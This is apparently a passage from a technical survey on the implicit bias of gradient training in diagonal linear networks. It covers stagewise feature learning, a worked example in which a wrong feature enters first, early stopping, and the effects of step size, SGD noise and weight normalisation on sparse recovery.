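In a diagonal linear network that starts from very small weights, features enter the model one at a time, and a feature that enters early may be missing from the final solution. The null space property concerns only that final solution, so it can hold even when training first selects a wrong feature. Stopping training early then gives a sparse model built on that wrong feature.

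### The stagewise algorithm

The solution formula for depth 2, x = 2α sinh(Aᵀν), explains why features enter separately. Let T = 4t/log(1/α) be a rescaled training time, and let

s(T) = ∫₀ᵀ Aᵀ(y − Ax) dT′.

The entry sᵢ adds up, over the course of training, the correlation of feature i with the current error, meaning the inner product of its column with y − Ax. Since Aᵀν equals s log(1/α), the formula gives

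|xᵢ| ≈ α^(1−|sᵢ|).

As α shrinks, this tends to zero whenever |sᵢ| is below 1. The coefficients stay bounded, so |sᵢ| cannot exceed 1 in the limit. A coefficient can therefore be nonzero only if sᵢ has reached 1 or −1, which leads to the following algorithm.

1. Start with x = 0 and s = 0.
2. Hold x fixed while each sᵢ changes at a rate equal to the correlation of feature i with the current error, until another entry reaches 1 or −1.
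3. Refit the model by minimising the squared error, with xᵢ ≥ 0 where sᵢ = 1, xᵢ ≤ 0 where sᵢ = −1, and xᵢ = 0 elsewhere.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no feature correlates with the error.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023), Pesme and Flammarion proved that gradient flow follows this path as α tends to zero. They assume only that the columns are in general position, which is almost surely true of continuous data. The loss falls at every refit, and the path ends at the ℓ1 minimiser. Between refits, the weights stay close to a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Researchers therefore call this behaviour saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Pesme and Flammarion later learned that Burger and colleagues had published the same algorithm in 2013 as a method for compressed sensing.

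Deeper networks follow the same sequence when their starting weights are equal. If the weights start unequal, each feature has its own threshold, given by the penalty factors in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues note that smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before a feature enters, but not the refit.

Because s changes continuously, a coefficient cannot jump from positive to negative. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two features and true coefficients −0.2 and 2. Feature 1 enters with a coefficient of +0.2, because it correlates positively with feature 2, which is not yet in the model. When feature 2 enters, feature 1's coefficient drops to zero. It reaches its true value of −0.2 only after s₁ has fallen from 1 to −1.

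### A wrong feature that enters first

The matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) is invertible, so its null space contains only the zero vector and the null space property holds trivially. For the outcomes y = (1, 0.9, 0), the only perfect fit has coefficients (1, 0.9, 0), which does not use feature 3.

The three features start with correlations of 1, 0.9 and 1.14 with the outcomes. Feature 3 has the largest correlation because it resembles both of the others, and it reaches the threshold first, at T = 1/1.14 ≈ 0.88. Refitting gives it a coefficient of 1.14/0.97 ≈ 1.18, where 0.97 is the squared length of its column. The remaining error has correlations of 0.29 with feature 1 and 0.19 with feature 2. When feature 3 enters, s₁ is 0.88 and s₂ is 0.79, so feature 1 is both closer to the threshold and more strongly correlated with the error, and it enters next.

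| T | Feature that enters | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Squared error after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.81 |
| 0.88 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 1.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 1.64 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Between T = 0.88 and T = 1.29, the model is as sparse as possible and has removed 74% of the squared error, but its only feature is the wrong one, and inspecting that feature's coefficient would not reveal the mistake.

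The stages separate this cleanly only when α is very small. At depth 2, the coefficient of feature 1 is already about α^0.12 when feature 3 enters, which is roughly 0.2 for α = 10⁻⁶ and 0.004 for α = 10⁻²⁰. At depth 3, an unused coefficient is about α/(1 − |sᵢ|)³, which is only 0.0005 for α = 10⁻⁶. A depth-3 network whose weights start at 0.01 therefore passes through a clear stage with feature 3 alone, from about t = 29 to t = 43.

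Feature 3 also takes a long time to disappear. At depth 2, once the other two coefficients have adjusted, its coefficient satisfies dx₃/dt ≈ −x₃², so it falls like 1/t. It takes about 10 units of time to fall to 0.1 and about 100 to fall to 0.01. By comparison, all three features have entered by t = 19 when α = 10⁻²⁰.

### When false features stay out

*Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (Osher, Ruan and colleagues, 2014) studies the same limiting path in compressed sensing and identifies a condition that keeps false features out. If there is no noise and only true features have entered, the error is a combination of the true columns. Suppose the regression of a false column on the true ones has coefficients bᵢ. The false feature's accumulated correlation is then Σbᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the accumulated correlation of true feature i. Each sᵢ is at most 1 in size, so the false feature's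 accumulated correlation is at most Σ|bᵢ| in size. If Σ|bᵢ| is below 1 for every false feature, none can reach the threshold. Statisticians call this the *irrepresentable condition*.

In the example, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.6, so the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails. Whether a false feature enters depends on the signs of the true coefficients. If they were 1 and −0.9, their contributions to s₃ would largely cancel, and feature 3 would never enter.

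The irrepresentable condition is stricter than ϱ < 1. A null space constant below 1 requires some dual certificate to exist, whereas the irrepresentable condition requires the shortest candidate vector to be a certificate for every choice of signs on the support. This stricter requirement controls the path as well as its end.

Uncorrelated features enter in order of how much each reduces the loss, but correlated features may enter in a different order, even when only true features enter. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) gave the first rigorous account of the stages in which correlated features are learned, for the case where all correlations are negative or zero. In one of its simulations, with four features, the last to enter had the second-largest final coefficient and reduced the loss the most.

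Pesme and Flammarion prove that the network learns the true features in order from largest coefficient to smallest, each at a time of about 1/|xᵢ|, if the data have a small enough restricted isometry constant δ and successive coefficients differ by more than 10δ‖x‖₂. For coefficients of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, δ must be below about 0.013. The number of Gaussian examples needed for a given δ grows like 1/δ², so guaranteeing the order takes far more data than guaranteeing the final solution.

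### Training time as an inverse penalty

The *regularisation path* of the lasso is the sequence of its solutions as the ℓ1 penalty shrinks to zero. Berthier (2026), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, shows that this path corresponds to the running average of the training path,

x̄(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ x dT′.

In the limit of small α, the average at time T minimises

½‖Ax − y‖₂² + (1/T)‖x‖₁,

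exactly under one assumption and approximately otherwise. Training time thus acts as an inverse penalty, and a single training run traces out the whole lasso path.

We can see why by rewriting the accumulated correlation as s(T) = T Aᵀ(y − Ax̄). A vector x̄ solves the lasso problem if every entry sᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and equals the sign of x̄ᵢ wherever x̄ᵢ is not zero. The algorithm always satisfies the bounds, and it also satisfies the sign condition as long as no feature moves away from its threshold after entering. Berthier's theorem assumes that each coefficient of the lasso solution, multiplied by T, only moves in one direction as T grows.

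The three-column example satisfies this assumption, although the lasso coefficient of feature 3 itself rises and then falls. The limiting training path drops feature 3, the wrong feature, at T = 1.64. From then on, the feature's lasso coefficient is 0.8/T, which reaches zero only in the limit of no penalty. At T = 10, the training path is at (1, 0.9, 0), while its average and the lasso solution are both (0.852, 0.752, 0.08).

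Averaging also explains why the lasso underestimates coefficients. Osher and colleagues illustrate this with a single observation that has one feature, equal to 1, and an outcome y > 0. At any time T > 1/y, the coefficient on the training path is y, while the lasso coefficient is y − 1/T. When the training path contains exactly the true features with the right signs, its coefficients are the ordinary least squares estimates for those features, which have no systematic bias.

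The assumption fails in Pesme and Flammarion's two-feature example, where a coefficient changes sign. For such cases, Berthier proves a bound on how far the average is from minimising the lasso objective. The bound grows when the lasso path reverses direction and shrinks as training continues. The assumption held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features. In the instances he plots, the average's objective exceeded the minimum by less than 4%, and the excess was about ten times smaller when the assumption held.

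### Stopping early on noisy data

Training to convergence on noisy outcomes brings in many false features, so Li, Hegde and colleagues describe early stopping as crucial for obtaining a sparse model. The connection to the lasso suggests how early to stop. Statisticians usually choose a lasso penalty proportional to the noise level, so the corresponding stopping time is inversely proportional to the noise level.

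A rough calculation shows why a good stopping time can exist. Suppose the features are nearly uncorrelated, each column has a mean squared entry of 1, and we divide the loss by the number of examples m. A true feature with coefficient b enters at about T = 1/|b|. A false feature correlates with the error only by chance, and the largest chance correlation among d features is about σ√(2 log d/m), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 300 examples, 1,000 features and σ = 1, this is 0.21. A true feature with coefficient 1 enters near T = 1, while the first false one enters near T = 4.7.

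Osher and colleagues prove that if the sums in the irrepresentable condition are at most 1 − η, then with high probability no false feature enters before T = (η/2σ)√(m/log d), which is 3.3η in this example. If the smallest true coefficient is also large enough compared with the noise, all true features have entered by T.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove a similar result for independent Gaussian features. When training starts near zero, on the order of s² + s log d examples are enough for all s true features to enter before any false one. They believe a sharper proof would remove the s² term. They also give a rule, usable during training, for stopping when the correlation between the next feature to enter and the current error is below a threshold calibrated to chance. Calibrating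 the threshold requires an upper bound on how many true features the model still has to learn.

Fine-tuning starts from a model fitted to a related task. A feature that the earlier model uses with the right sign starts at its threshold, a missing feature starts a distance of 1 away, and one with the wrong sign starts a distance of 2 away. False features from the earlier model also start at the threshold, so they can remain in the model when training stops.

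These guarantees apply in the limit as α goes to 0, and Declèves and colleagues have not extended theirs to correlated features. When features are correlated, there may be no time at which stopping gives the correct model. In the three-column example, if noise changes the third outcome from 0 to 0.1, the features still enter in the same order, but the final solution is (0.88, 0.78, 0.2), and the wrong feature stays in the model from its entry to the end of training. If the noise is −0.1 instead, the model contains exactly the two correct features from about T = 1.5 to T = 41.5. Stopping earlier gives a wrong model, and after that interval feature 3 returns with a negative coefficient.

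### Convergence speed and generalisation

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculate typical behaviour for Gaussian features when the numbers of examples and features are large and in a fixed ratio. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the coupled paths of all d coefficients with the random path of one typical coefficient. The equation for this path contains averages over the path's own distribution, so one has to solve for the path and the averages together.

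For small α, the loss barely changes at first, then falls on a timescale of log(1/α) as coefficients become noticeable one after another. With unlimited data, the time each coefficient takes to become noticeable is inversely proportional to its true size, which agrees with the stagewise algorithm.

Their main new result is that, late in training, with more features than examples and no weight penalty, the loss approaches its limit like e^(−2γt), where the rate γ falls as α shrinks. If the true vector is sparse, a smaller α also gives a lower error on new data at convergence, so better predictions take longer to reach. The result shows that training with small starting weights is still slow near the solution, whereas earlier work had attributed the slowness to the escape from zero.

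The three-column example shows one way this can happen. Only feature 3 can correct an error in the third outcome, and its coefficient shrinks at a rate of 2α once it is much smaller than α. Features that the final model hardly uses have tiny effective step sizes, so any error that only they can correct disappears slowly.

With weight decay, training ends at a lasso solution for every α, but the loss converges more slowly than any exponential. Starting from a large α, the network first fits the data with a dense solution that predicts poorly. It switches to a sparse one much later, after a time of about log(α)/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Nishiyama and Imaizumi connect this delayed improvement to *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data.

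Their derivation of the convergence rate is heuristic. They prove the mean-field equation only over finite training times, for a modified network that cuts off very large weights. Simulations with 500 Gaussian features agree closely with the predictions. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the predicted test errors at convergence were accurate. The measured convergence rates differed from the predicted ones, but both fell as the starting weights shrank.

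## Step size, gradient noise and weight normalisation

Large training steps act much like smaller starting weights because they shrink the effective initialisation scale, but the amount of shrinkage can differ between features. If the scale shrinks about equally for all features, as it does when each step uses one random example, training ends closer to the ℓ1 minimiser. If it shrinks most for the relevant features, as in gradient descent on the full data set, the solution is denser. Weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of the weight vector separately, also lowers the effective scale, without needing large steps.

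### What one step changes

In this section the loss is ‖Ax − y‖₂²/(2m), the average over m examples, and g is its gradient with respect to x. At depth 2, let p = u + v and q = u − v, so that each coefficient is a product, x = u² − v² = pq. The network then has two layers, with weights p and q. A gradient step of size η changes them to p − zq and q − zp, where z = ηg. Squaring and subtracting gives

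p² − q² → (1 − z²)(p² − q²).

Under gradient flow this balance between the layers stays constant, because it equals 4uv and uv stays at α. A discrete step multiplies it by 1 − z². Since z differs between features, each feature i ends training with its own effective scale,

αᵢ = α exp(−Qᵢ), where Qᵢ = −Σ log|1 − zᵢ²|

and the sum runs over all steps. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* introduced Q, the *gain*. For small steps it is close to the sum of the zᵢ².

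The gain does not depend on the sign of the gradient, but the solution does. A step multiplies u by 1 − z and v by 1 + z, so the two weights accumulate different errors relative to gradient flow. In October 2026 Sanyal and colleagues named the difference the *drift*,

Dᵢ = Σ [log|(1 + zᵢ)/(1 − zᵢ)| − 2zᵢ],

which is close to the sum of ⅔zᵢ³ for small steps. If training converges to a perfect fit, the endpoint minimises

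Σᵢ [xᵢ arsinh(xᵢ/2αᵢ) − √(xᵢ² + 4αᵢ²)] + Σᵢ Dᵢxᵢ

among all perfect fits. This is the potential H_α from gradient flow with a separate scale for each feature and an extra linear term.

For coefficients much larger than α, both quantities act as changes to the penalty on each feature. The penalty per unit of coefficient is roughly log(1/α) + Q + D for a positive coefficient and log(1/α) + Q − D for a negative one. While a positive coefficient is growing, its gradient is negative, so D is negative and cancels part of the gain. For example, in a step with z = −0.93, the gain rises by 2.0, but the penalty on a positive coefficient rises by only 0.54.

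### A recovery theorem for large steps

Sanyal and colleagues use gain and drift to bound the distance from the trained solution x̂ to a chosen sparse solution x* with support S. They assume that ‖n_S‖₁ ≤ c‖n_{Sᶜ}‖₁ on the null space, with some finite constant c, and that gradient descent converges to a perfect fit. Then

‖x̂ − x*‖₁ ≤ (1 + c) · 2Σ_{j∉S} αⱼ · sinh(cR + max_{j∉S} |Dⱼ|),

where R is the largest value of |arsinh(x*ᵢ/2αᵢ) + Dᵢ| on the support. The proof follows the earlier one for gradient flow, with the null space inequality in place of the definition of ϱ.

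Setting gain and drift to zero should recover the small-step result. If x* has k nonzero entries, the largest of size M, then R is about log(M/α) and the bound becomes approximately

(1 + c)(d − k) M^c α^(1−c).

This has the same form as the rate of Matt and Stöger, with c in place of ϱ. The constant c covers every choice of signs on the support, while ϱ covers only one, so ϱ is never larger than c and their exponent can be better.

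The theorem allows c to be 1 or more, but then smaller starting weights no longer help. At c = 1 and without gain or drift, the bound tends to 2(d − k)M. For larger c, the bound must grow as α shrinks, because x* may not be the ℓ1 minimiser. In the three-column example, the two-feature solution has c = √2, and training moves away from it as α shrinks.

Unequal gain can still make the bound small when c ≥ 1. Raising the gain by one on every feature outside S divides the bound by e ≈ 2.7, while raising it by one on every feature in S multiplies the bound by about e^c. Suitable drift on the support can also reduce R. But gain and drift depend on the whole training run, so one has to train the network before evaluating the bound. One therefore cannot predict the result of training with large steps from the null space inequality alone.

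### The edge of stability

Sanyal and colleagues tested the theory on the three-column example with outcomes y = (3.1, 3.1). The perfect fits between the sparse and the dense solution are 3.1 · (t/√2, t/√2, 1 − t), with t = 0 for the sparse one. They trained for 500 steps with step sizes of 0.3 and 0.4. The step size of 0.3 gave a solution close to the sparse one, and 0.4 gave a solution with more weight on features 1 and 2.

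We can calculate the run at 0.3 directly, using α = 0.0008, the scale from another of their runs. Feature 3 accumulates a gain of about 10.0 with a drift of −6.8, and the other two features each accumulate a gain of about 3.1 with a drift of −1.3.

| Calculation at α = 0.0008 | t |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Same gain, with the drift set to zero | 0.94 |

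Without the drift, the potential would predict an almost completely dense solution. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* treated the drift as negligible because it only shifts the reference point of the Bregman divergence, by no more than about α. In this run the shift is below 0.0002 in every coordinate, but it still matters because the gain has reduced the effective scale of feature 3 to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is much smaller than the shift. With both the gain and the drift included, the recovery theorem bounds the error by 1.5, close to the actual error of 1.3.

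As long as |z| < 1, the combined effect of gain and drift in each step favours the dense solution. The drift can limit the shift towards that solution but not reverse it, so it does not make large steps better than small ones here.

The result at 0.4 has a simpler explanation. The *sharpness* of the loss is its largest curvature, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the previous error. In this example the lowest possible sharpness of a perfect fit is

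3.1 · (2 − (2 − √2)t),

which falls from 6.2 at the sparse solution to 4.4 at the dense one. At η = 0.3 the limit is 6.7, so every solution on the segment can be stable. At η = 0.4 the limit is 5, which rules out every solution with t below 0.66. The coefficient of feature 3 can then be at most 1.05, far below the 3.1 of the sparse solution, however small the starting weights are.

Near this limit the loss oscillates, often for a long time, before it converges or diverges. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*. According to *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, full-batch gradient descent from small weights first follows gradient flow towards the sparse solution. If that solution is too sharp, the coefficients on its support start to oscillate, while the others hardly move because their weights are close to zero. The oscillating coefficients then gradually shrink towards zero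 until the sharpness is low enough for training to converge.

During the oscillation, consecutive gradients are nearly opposite, so their contributions to the drift cancel while those to the gain add up. The drift therefore builds up mainly early in training, when gradients keep their sign, and can't offset the gain that accumulates on the support later.

### Noise from random batches

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each gradient from a random batch of examples instead of the full data set. Unlike ordinary regression, a diagonal network reaches a different solution with SGD than with full-batch gradient descent.

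Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed the case of small steps. They modelled SGD as gradient flow with added random noise whose size and direction match those of the batch gradients. For a suitable step size, they proved that with high probability this process converges to a perfect fit, and that it minimises the same potential as gradient flow with the scales

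αᵢ = α exp(−4ηcᵢ ∫L dt).

Here cᵢ is the mean squared value of feature i, and L is a quarter of the mean squared error, integrated over all of training. If all features have the same mean square, the noise has the same effect as smaller starting weights. The noise shrinks as the error shrinks, so training converges even at a constant step size.

Slower convergence makes the integral larger and the effective scale smaller. For small α, the integral is about ‖g‖₁ log(‖g‖₁/α) up to constants, where g is again the ℓ1 minimiser. The noise therefore shrinks the scale by a factor that is itself a power of α, so the solution approaches the minimiser at a better exponent than 1 − ϱ. (Pesme and colleagues need a stronger assumption for this last step.)

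They checked the formula on 40 Gaussian examples with 100 features, five of them true. They calculated the effective scales from the loss of an SGD run, then ran full-batch gradient descent from those scales and reached approximately the same solution. Adding random noise to the labels during training increases the integral further and makes the solution sparser, though too much noise can prevent convergence. The theory in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) suggests that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, should recover sparse vectors more efficiently than SGD under such label noise.

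With larger steps, how the gain is distributed across features matters as much as its total. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* shows that the total is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. In the paper's experiments, the first few gradients largely determined the distribution. For independent Gaussian features, the first full-batch gradient is close to the negative of the true vector, so nearly all the gain falls on the true features and raises their penalty. The gradient from a single example has a similar size on all features, so the gain is nearly uniform. In a test with 20 examples and 30 features, three of them true, larger steps lowered the final test error of SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent.

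The table shows how much the batch size affects the average squared gradient at the start of training, calculated for four true coefficients of 1 and Gaussian features with variance 1.

| Examples in the batch | True feature | False feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 48 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 13 |

So SGD with batches of 12 still penalises true features considerably more than false ones.

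### Redistributing the gain

Sanyal and colleagues designed a modified update that reverses this pattern. It multiplies u by (1 − z + z²)/√M and v by (1 + z + z²)/√M, where M is the largest value of 1 + z² + z⁴ over all features. This multiplies each feature's balance by (1 + z² + z⁴)/M. The factor is 1 for the feature with the largest gradient, so its balance does not change, and below 1 for features with smaller gradients, so their penalty rises. The update can be computed without knowing the support.

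One experiment compared the modified update with gradient descent and SGD, using batches of 12 for SGD, on noiseless data with 48 examples and 768 Gaussian features, four of them true. All three methods ran for 10,000 passes over the data, the first 500 with a step size of 0.35 and the rest with 0.05 so that they would converge. All of them reached the edge of stability. The modified update ended much closer to the true vector than the other two, and lowering the step size did not fix this for gradient descent or SGD. The modified update also did better at a constant step size of 0.1 with SGD batches of four, although it converged more slowly.

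SGD's failure seems to conflict with the earlier finding that large steps help it. Batch size probably explains part of the difference, since the earlier experiment used single examples. The comparison also concerns distance to the true vector, so SGD could have improved on gradient descent and still done worse than the modified update.

Small steps remain a strong alternative to large ones. On the same regression problem, Sanyal and colleagues also minimised the gradient-flow potential directly and got a sparser solution than large-step gradient descent did. Their convergence proof for the modified update covers only step sizes much smaller than those in the main experiment. The update also relies on true features having larger gradients than false ones. That assumption is reasonable for independent features but fails in the previous section's example, where the false feature had the largest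 gradient at the start.

They also looked for gain and drift in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained DeiT-Small, an image classifier, for 300 passes over the ImageNet data set and tracked the singular values of the matrices that determine its attention. The counterpart of sparsity here is low rank, meaning few singular values are large. As in the diagonal network, drift grew early and then levelled off while gain kept growing. Of three combinations of step size and batch size, the one with the most drift had the lowest effective rank, about 1,816, compared with 1,959 and 1,981 for the other two (the maximum is 4,608).

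Sanyal and colleagues call this result "suggestive only". Their measurement does not account for the rotation of the singular vectors, and the optimiser, Muon, does not update each coordinate separately as gradient descent does. The low-rank run also had the largest ratio of step size to batch size, so gradient noise could explain its rank equally well. Its accuracy was 79.2%, slightly lower than the other two runs' 79.7% and 79.6%.

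### Weight normalisation

Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, is one remedy for the slow start from small weights. Chou and colleagues describe a version for diagonal networks that guarantees the loss falls at order 1/t² rather than 1/t. Weight normalisation instead allows training to start from larger weights.

Chou, Rauhut and Ward (2023), in *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization*, study networks with non-negative coefficients x = w^D. They write the weight vector as w = r b/‖b‖₂ and train its length r and direction b by gradient flow, with the length moving at θ times the rate of the direction. Let r₀ be the starting length and N = ‖A†y‖₂ the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perfect fit. They define the magnification factor

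K = (r₀/N^(1/D)) exp((N^(2/D) − r₀²)/(2θ)).

Suppose that b starts with length 1 and positive entries, and that θ ≤ r₀² ≤ N^(2/D). Suppose that a non-negative perfect fit exists, that the null space contains a vector with only positive entries, and that training converges, which is proven at depth 2. Then the final ℓ1 norm satisfies the same bound as ordinary gradient flow started with every weight divided by K. The effective initialisation scale is therefore at most α/K^D.

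A small θ helps because the direction changes faster than the length, so training can concentrate the weights on a few features while all the coefficients are still small, much as it does from a tiny initialisation. But if the length moves at r² times the rate of the direction, the magnification disappears, and in the experiments the results matched those of ordinary gradient descent.

The theorem considerably understates the effect. At depth 2 the proof gives the effective scale exactly, as

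α · (‖x‖₁/r₀²) · exp(−(‖x‖₁ − r₀²)/θ),

where x is the final solution. The theorem replaces ‖x‖₁ by its lower bound N. In one experiment with 150 Gaussian examples and 1,000 features, ten true coefficients summed to 10, the starting coefficients summed to 0.1, and θ was 0.1. If all the true coefficients are 1, the theorem guarantees an effective scale about 6,000 times smaller than α. For equal starting weights the exact formula gives about 10⁻⁴⁵, compared with α = 10⁻⁴. The measured error was more than 170,000 times smaller than that of ordinary gradient descent from the same start. At depth 3 it was about 92,000 times smaller. Making θ very small eventually causes numerical instability.

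The proof does not cover coefficients of both signs, because many different pairs u and v then give the same x. Weight normalisation still helped in an experiment with signed coefficients, but less. The assumption about the null space also excludes some simple problems, such as the three-column example, where every null-space vector has entries of both signs. For a Gaussian matrix, the assumption almost certainly holds when the number of examples is far below half the number of features. But it fails whenever some example has only positive feature values, as with uncentred heights, weights and blood pressures, because a row of positive numbers cannot have a zero inner product with a vector of positive numbers.

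## Networks that build their own features

The null space property describes the result of training when each feature has its own chain of weights, the loss is the squared error, training reaches a perfect fit, and the data matrix stays fixed. Most practical networks violate several of these assumptions. Using full weight matrices removes the preference for few features. Classification losses keep that preference but change the norm. ReLU networks have their own recovery condition, but it applies to the network with the smallest weights among those that fit the data, and gradient descent may reach a different one.

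### Fully connected linear networks

In a fully connected linear network, every hidden neuron can receive every feature. Such a network can represent the same linear rules as a diagonal one, but training leads to different solutions. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi proved in *A unifying view on implicit bias in training linear neural networks* (2020) that with a single output, gradient flow approaches the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm as the starting weights shrink. This holds at every depth if the loss tends to zero.

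The table compares three architectures of depth 2 on one training example with feature values 1 and 2 and outcome 1. It shows the limits for small starting weights.

| Network | Solution | What is smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (0.2, 0.4) | ℓ2 norm |
| Diagonal | (0, 0.5) | ℓ1 norm |
| Convolutional | (0.33, 0.33) | ℓ1 norm after a Fourier transform |

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of the input. With two features, it favours solutions in which the sum or the difference of the coefficients is zero.

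The architecture determines the coordinates in which a solution is sparse. For a class of linear networks that includes diagonal and some convolutional ones, Yun and colleagues identify a matrix S such that the network processes an input a as a diagonal network would process Sa. When training starts from small, equal weights, recovery then depends on whether ASᵀ, rather than A, has the null space property.

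A fully connected network does not single out any input coordinates. Rotating all the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first weight matrix, and random Gaussian weights are equally likely in every rotation. Any norm that training favours must therefore be unchanged by rotation, which rules out the ℓ1 norm but not the ℓ2 norm.

No useful condition for sparse recovery remains in this case. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm is the part of the true vector that is perpendicular to the null space. It recovers every vector with one nonzero entry only if the null space contains just the zero vector, which takes as many independent examples as features. With 300 patients and 1,000 independent Gaussian measurements per patient, the solution keeps on average 30% of the true vector's squared length.

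### Low rank and readable neurons

With several outputs, the network computes Wa for a matrix W, and small starting weights tend to produce a W of low rank. The *singular values* of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values. According to Simon and colleagues, analyses of deep linear networks consistently find that training learns the directions with the largest singular values first. Small starting weights, greater depth, noise from small batches and weight decay all strengthen the effect. This resembles the stagewise learning of diagonal networks, with directions in place of features.

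Low-rank recovery has a null space condition based on the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. Minimising this norm recovers every matrix of rank at most r if and only if, for every nonzero matrix that the measurements map to zero, the r largest singular values sum to less than the rest combined. But gradient training provably reaches the smallest nuclear norm only in special cases. In the case Yun and colleagues cite, the measurement matrices commute and every layer starts as a small multiple of the identity.

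Ordinary regression with several outputs fails the condition whenever A has a nonzero null-space vector v. A matrix with v as one row and zeros elsewhere has only one nonzero singular value, and adding it to the weight matrix changes no prediction on the training examples.

Low rank is also different from using few features. The 2 × 2 identity matrix connects each output to one feature and has rank 2 and nuclear norm 2. The 2 × 2 matrix with every entry equal to ½ connects each output to both features but has rank 1 and nuclear norm 1.

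The hidden neurons can be even harder to interpret. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons carries two properties of the input, p and q, so that its activations have rank 2. Neuron i has activation bᵢp + cᵢq, and after training from random weights, almost every neuron responds to both properties. Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the predictions nor the size of the weights, so nothing in training aligns p with one neuron and q with another. Someone who finds the plane containing the activations still has to choose two directions within it, and infinitely many pairs span that plane.

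### Classification losses

When a linear rule separates the classes, a classification loss such as Σ exp(−yᵢ⟨aᵢ, x⟩), with labels yᵢ = ±1, has no minimum at finite coefficients, so only their direction can converge. Yun and colleagues proved that for a diagonal network of depth D, this direction is a stationary point of the problem

minimise Σⱼ |xⱼ|^(2/D) subject to yᵢ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every example i.

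The solutions are *maximum-margin* classifiers. For their size in the 2/D quasi-norm, they keep the examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. The proof assumes that the gradient with respect to x converges in direction. The published version of the paper claimed to avoid this assumption, but Yun and colleagues later corrected the claim.

Depth changes the target here, unlike in regression from small equal weights. Two examples with label +1 and feature values (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4) give the same matrix as in the earlier comparison of weight penalties. Again, the two-feature solution, here (1, 1, 0), has the smaller ℓ1 norm, and the one-feature solution, (0, 0, 2.5), has the smaller sum of 2/3 powers. The global minimum is therefore the two-feature classifier at depth 2 and the one-feature classifier at depth 3.

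Gradient flow from equal starting weights does not find the global minimum at depth 3. Because features 1 and 2 are symmetric, the gradient of feature 3 is always 0.8 times theirs. Under the depth-3 weight equation, the coefficients of features 1 and 2 then grow without limit, while that of feature 3 levels off at about 125α. If feature 3's weights start more than 25% larger than the others, training ends at the one-feature classifier instead, however small the starting weights are.

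At depth 2, the direction tends to (1, 1, 0) from any positive starting weights, but extremely slowly. For equal starting weights, the ratio of feature 3's coefficient to feature 1's is about (α/x₁)^0.2. The exponent is 1 − ϱ, where ϱ = 0.8 is the null space constant of the two-feature solution in regression on the same data. The ratio therefore shrinks as the coefficients grow, just as it does when α is reduced, but the coefficients grow only like the logarithm of the inverse loss. At a loss of 10⁻⁵, the ratio is 0.62 for α = 1 and 0.10 for α = 10⁻⁴. With α = 1, the loss would have to fall to about e^(−104,000) for the ratio to reach 0.10.

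This agrees with what Yun and colleagues saw in a classification experiment with two examples. After two million steps, the loss was around 10⁻⁵ or lower, but the classifiers still depended noticeably on the starting weights. The theory's independence from initialisation may therefore matter little in practice.

Labels also contain less information than numerical outcomes. A small enough change in the true coefficients leaves every label the same unless an example lies exactly on the boundary. So no condition on A can guarantee exact recovery, and a finite set of labels determines the true direction only approximately.

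### Training without a perfect fit

The regression results assume that training reaches zero error. Pretraining of large language models does not reach zero error, because many passages have several plausible continuations and most passages appear too rarely in the training data for a model to memorise which continuation followed.

A diagonal network's implicit bias does not require a perfect fit. The formula x = 2α sinh(Aᵀν) holds throughout training, so the coefficients always minimise H_α among all vectors that make the same predictions. As α shrinks, their ℓ1 norm approaches the smallest possible for those predictions.

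But the predictions may still be far from the outcomes, and then the null space property implies little about the true features. In the earlier example where a wrong feature enters first, the matrix is invertible, so no other vector gives the same predictions as the intermediate model, but that model is still wrong.

When examples outnumber features and outcomes are noisy, a perfect fit usually doesn't exist. If the columns of A are linearly independent, the null space contains only the zero vector and the squared error has a single minimiser. The parametrisation then affects only the path gradient descent takes to that minimiser, so the relevant guarantees are those for the lasso and early stopping, such as the irrepresentable condition.

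### A matrix that changes during training

A ReLU neuron with input weights h outputs max(0, ⟨h, a⟩), so each training example either turns it on or leaves it off. Let P be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example that turns the neuron on and a 0 for each of the others. The neuron's outputs on the training set are PAh, and a two-layer network with output weights rⱼ predicts

Σⱼ PⱼA(rⱼhⱼ).

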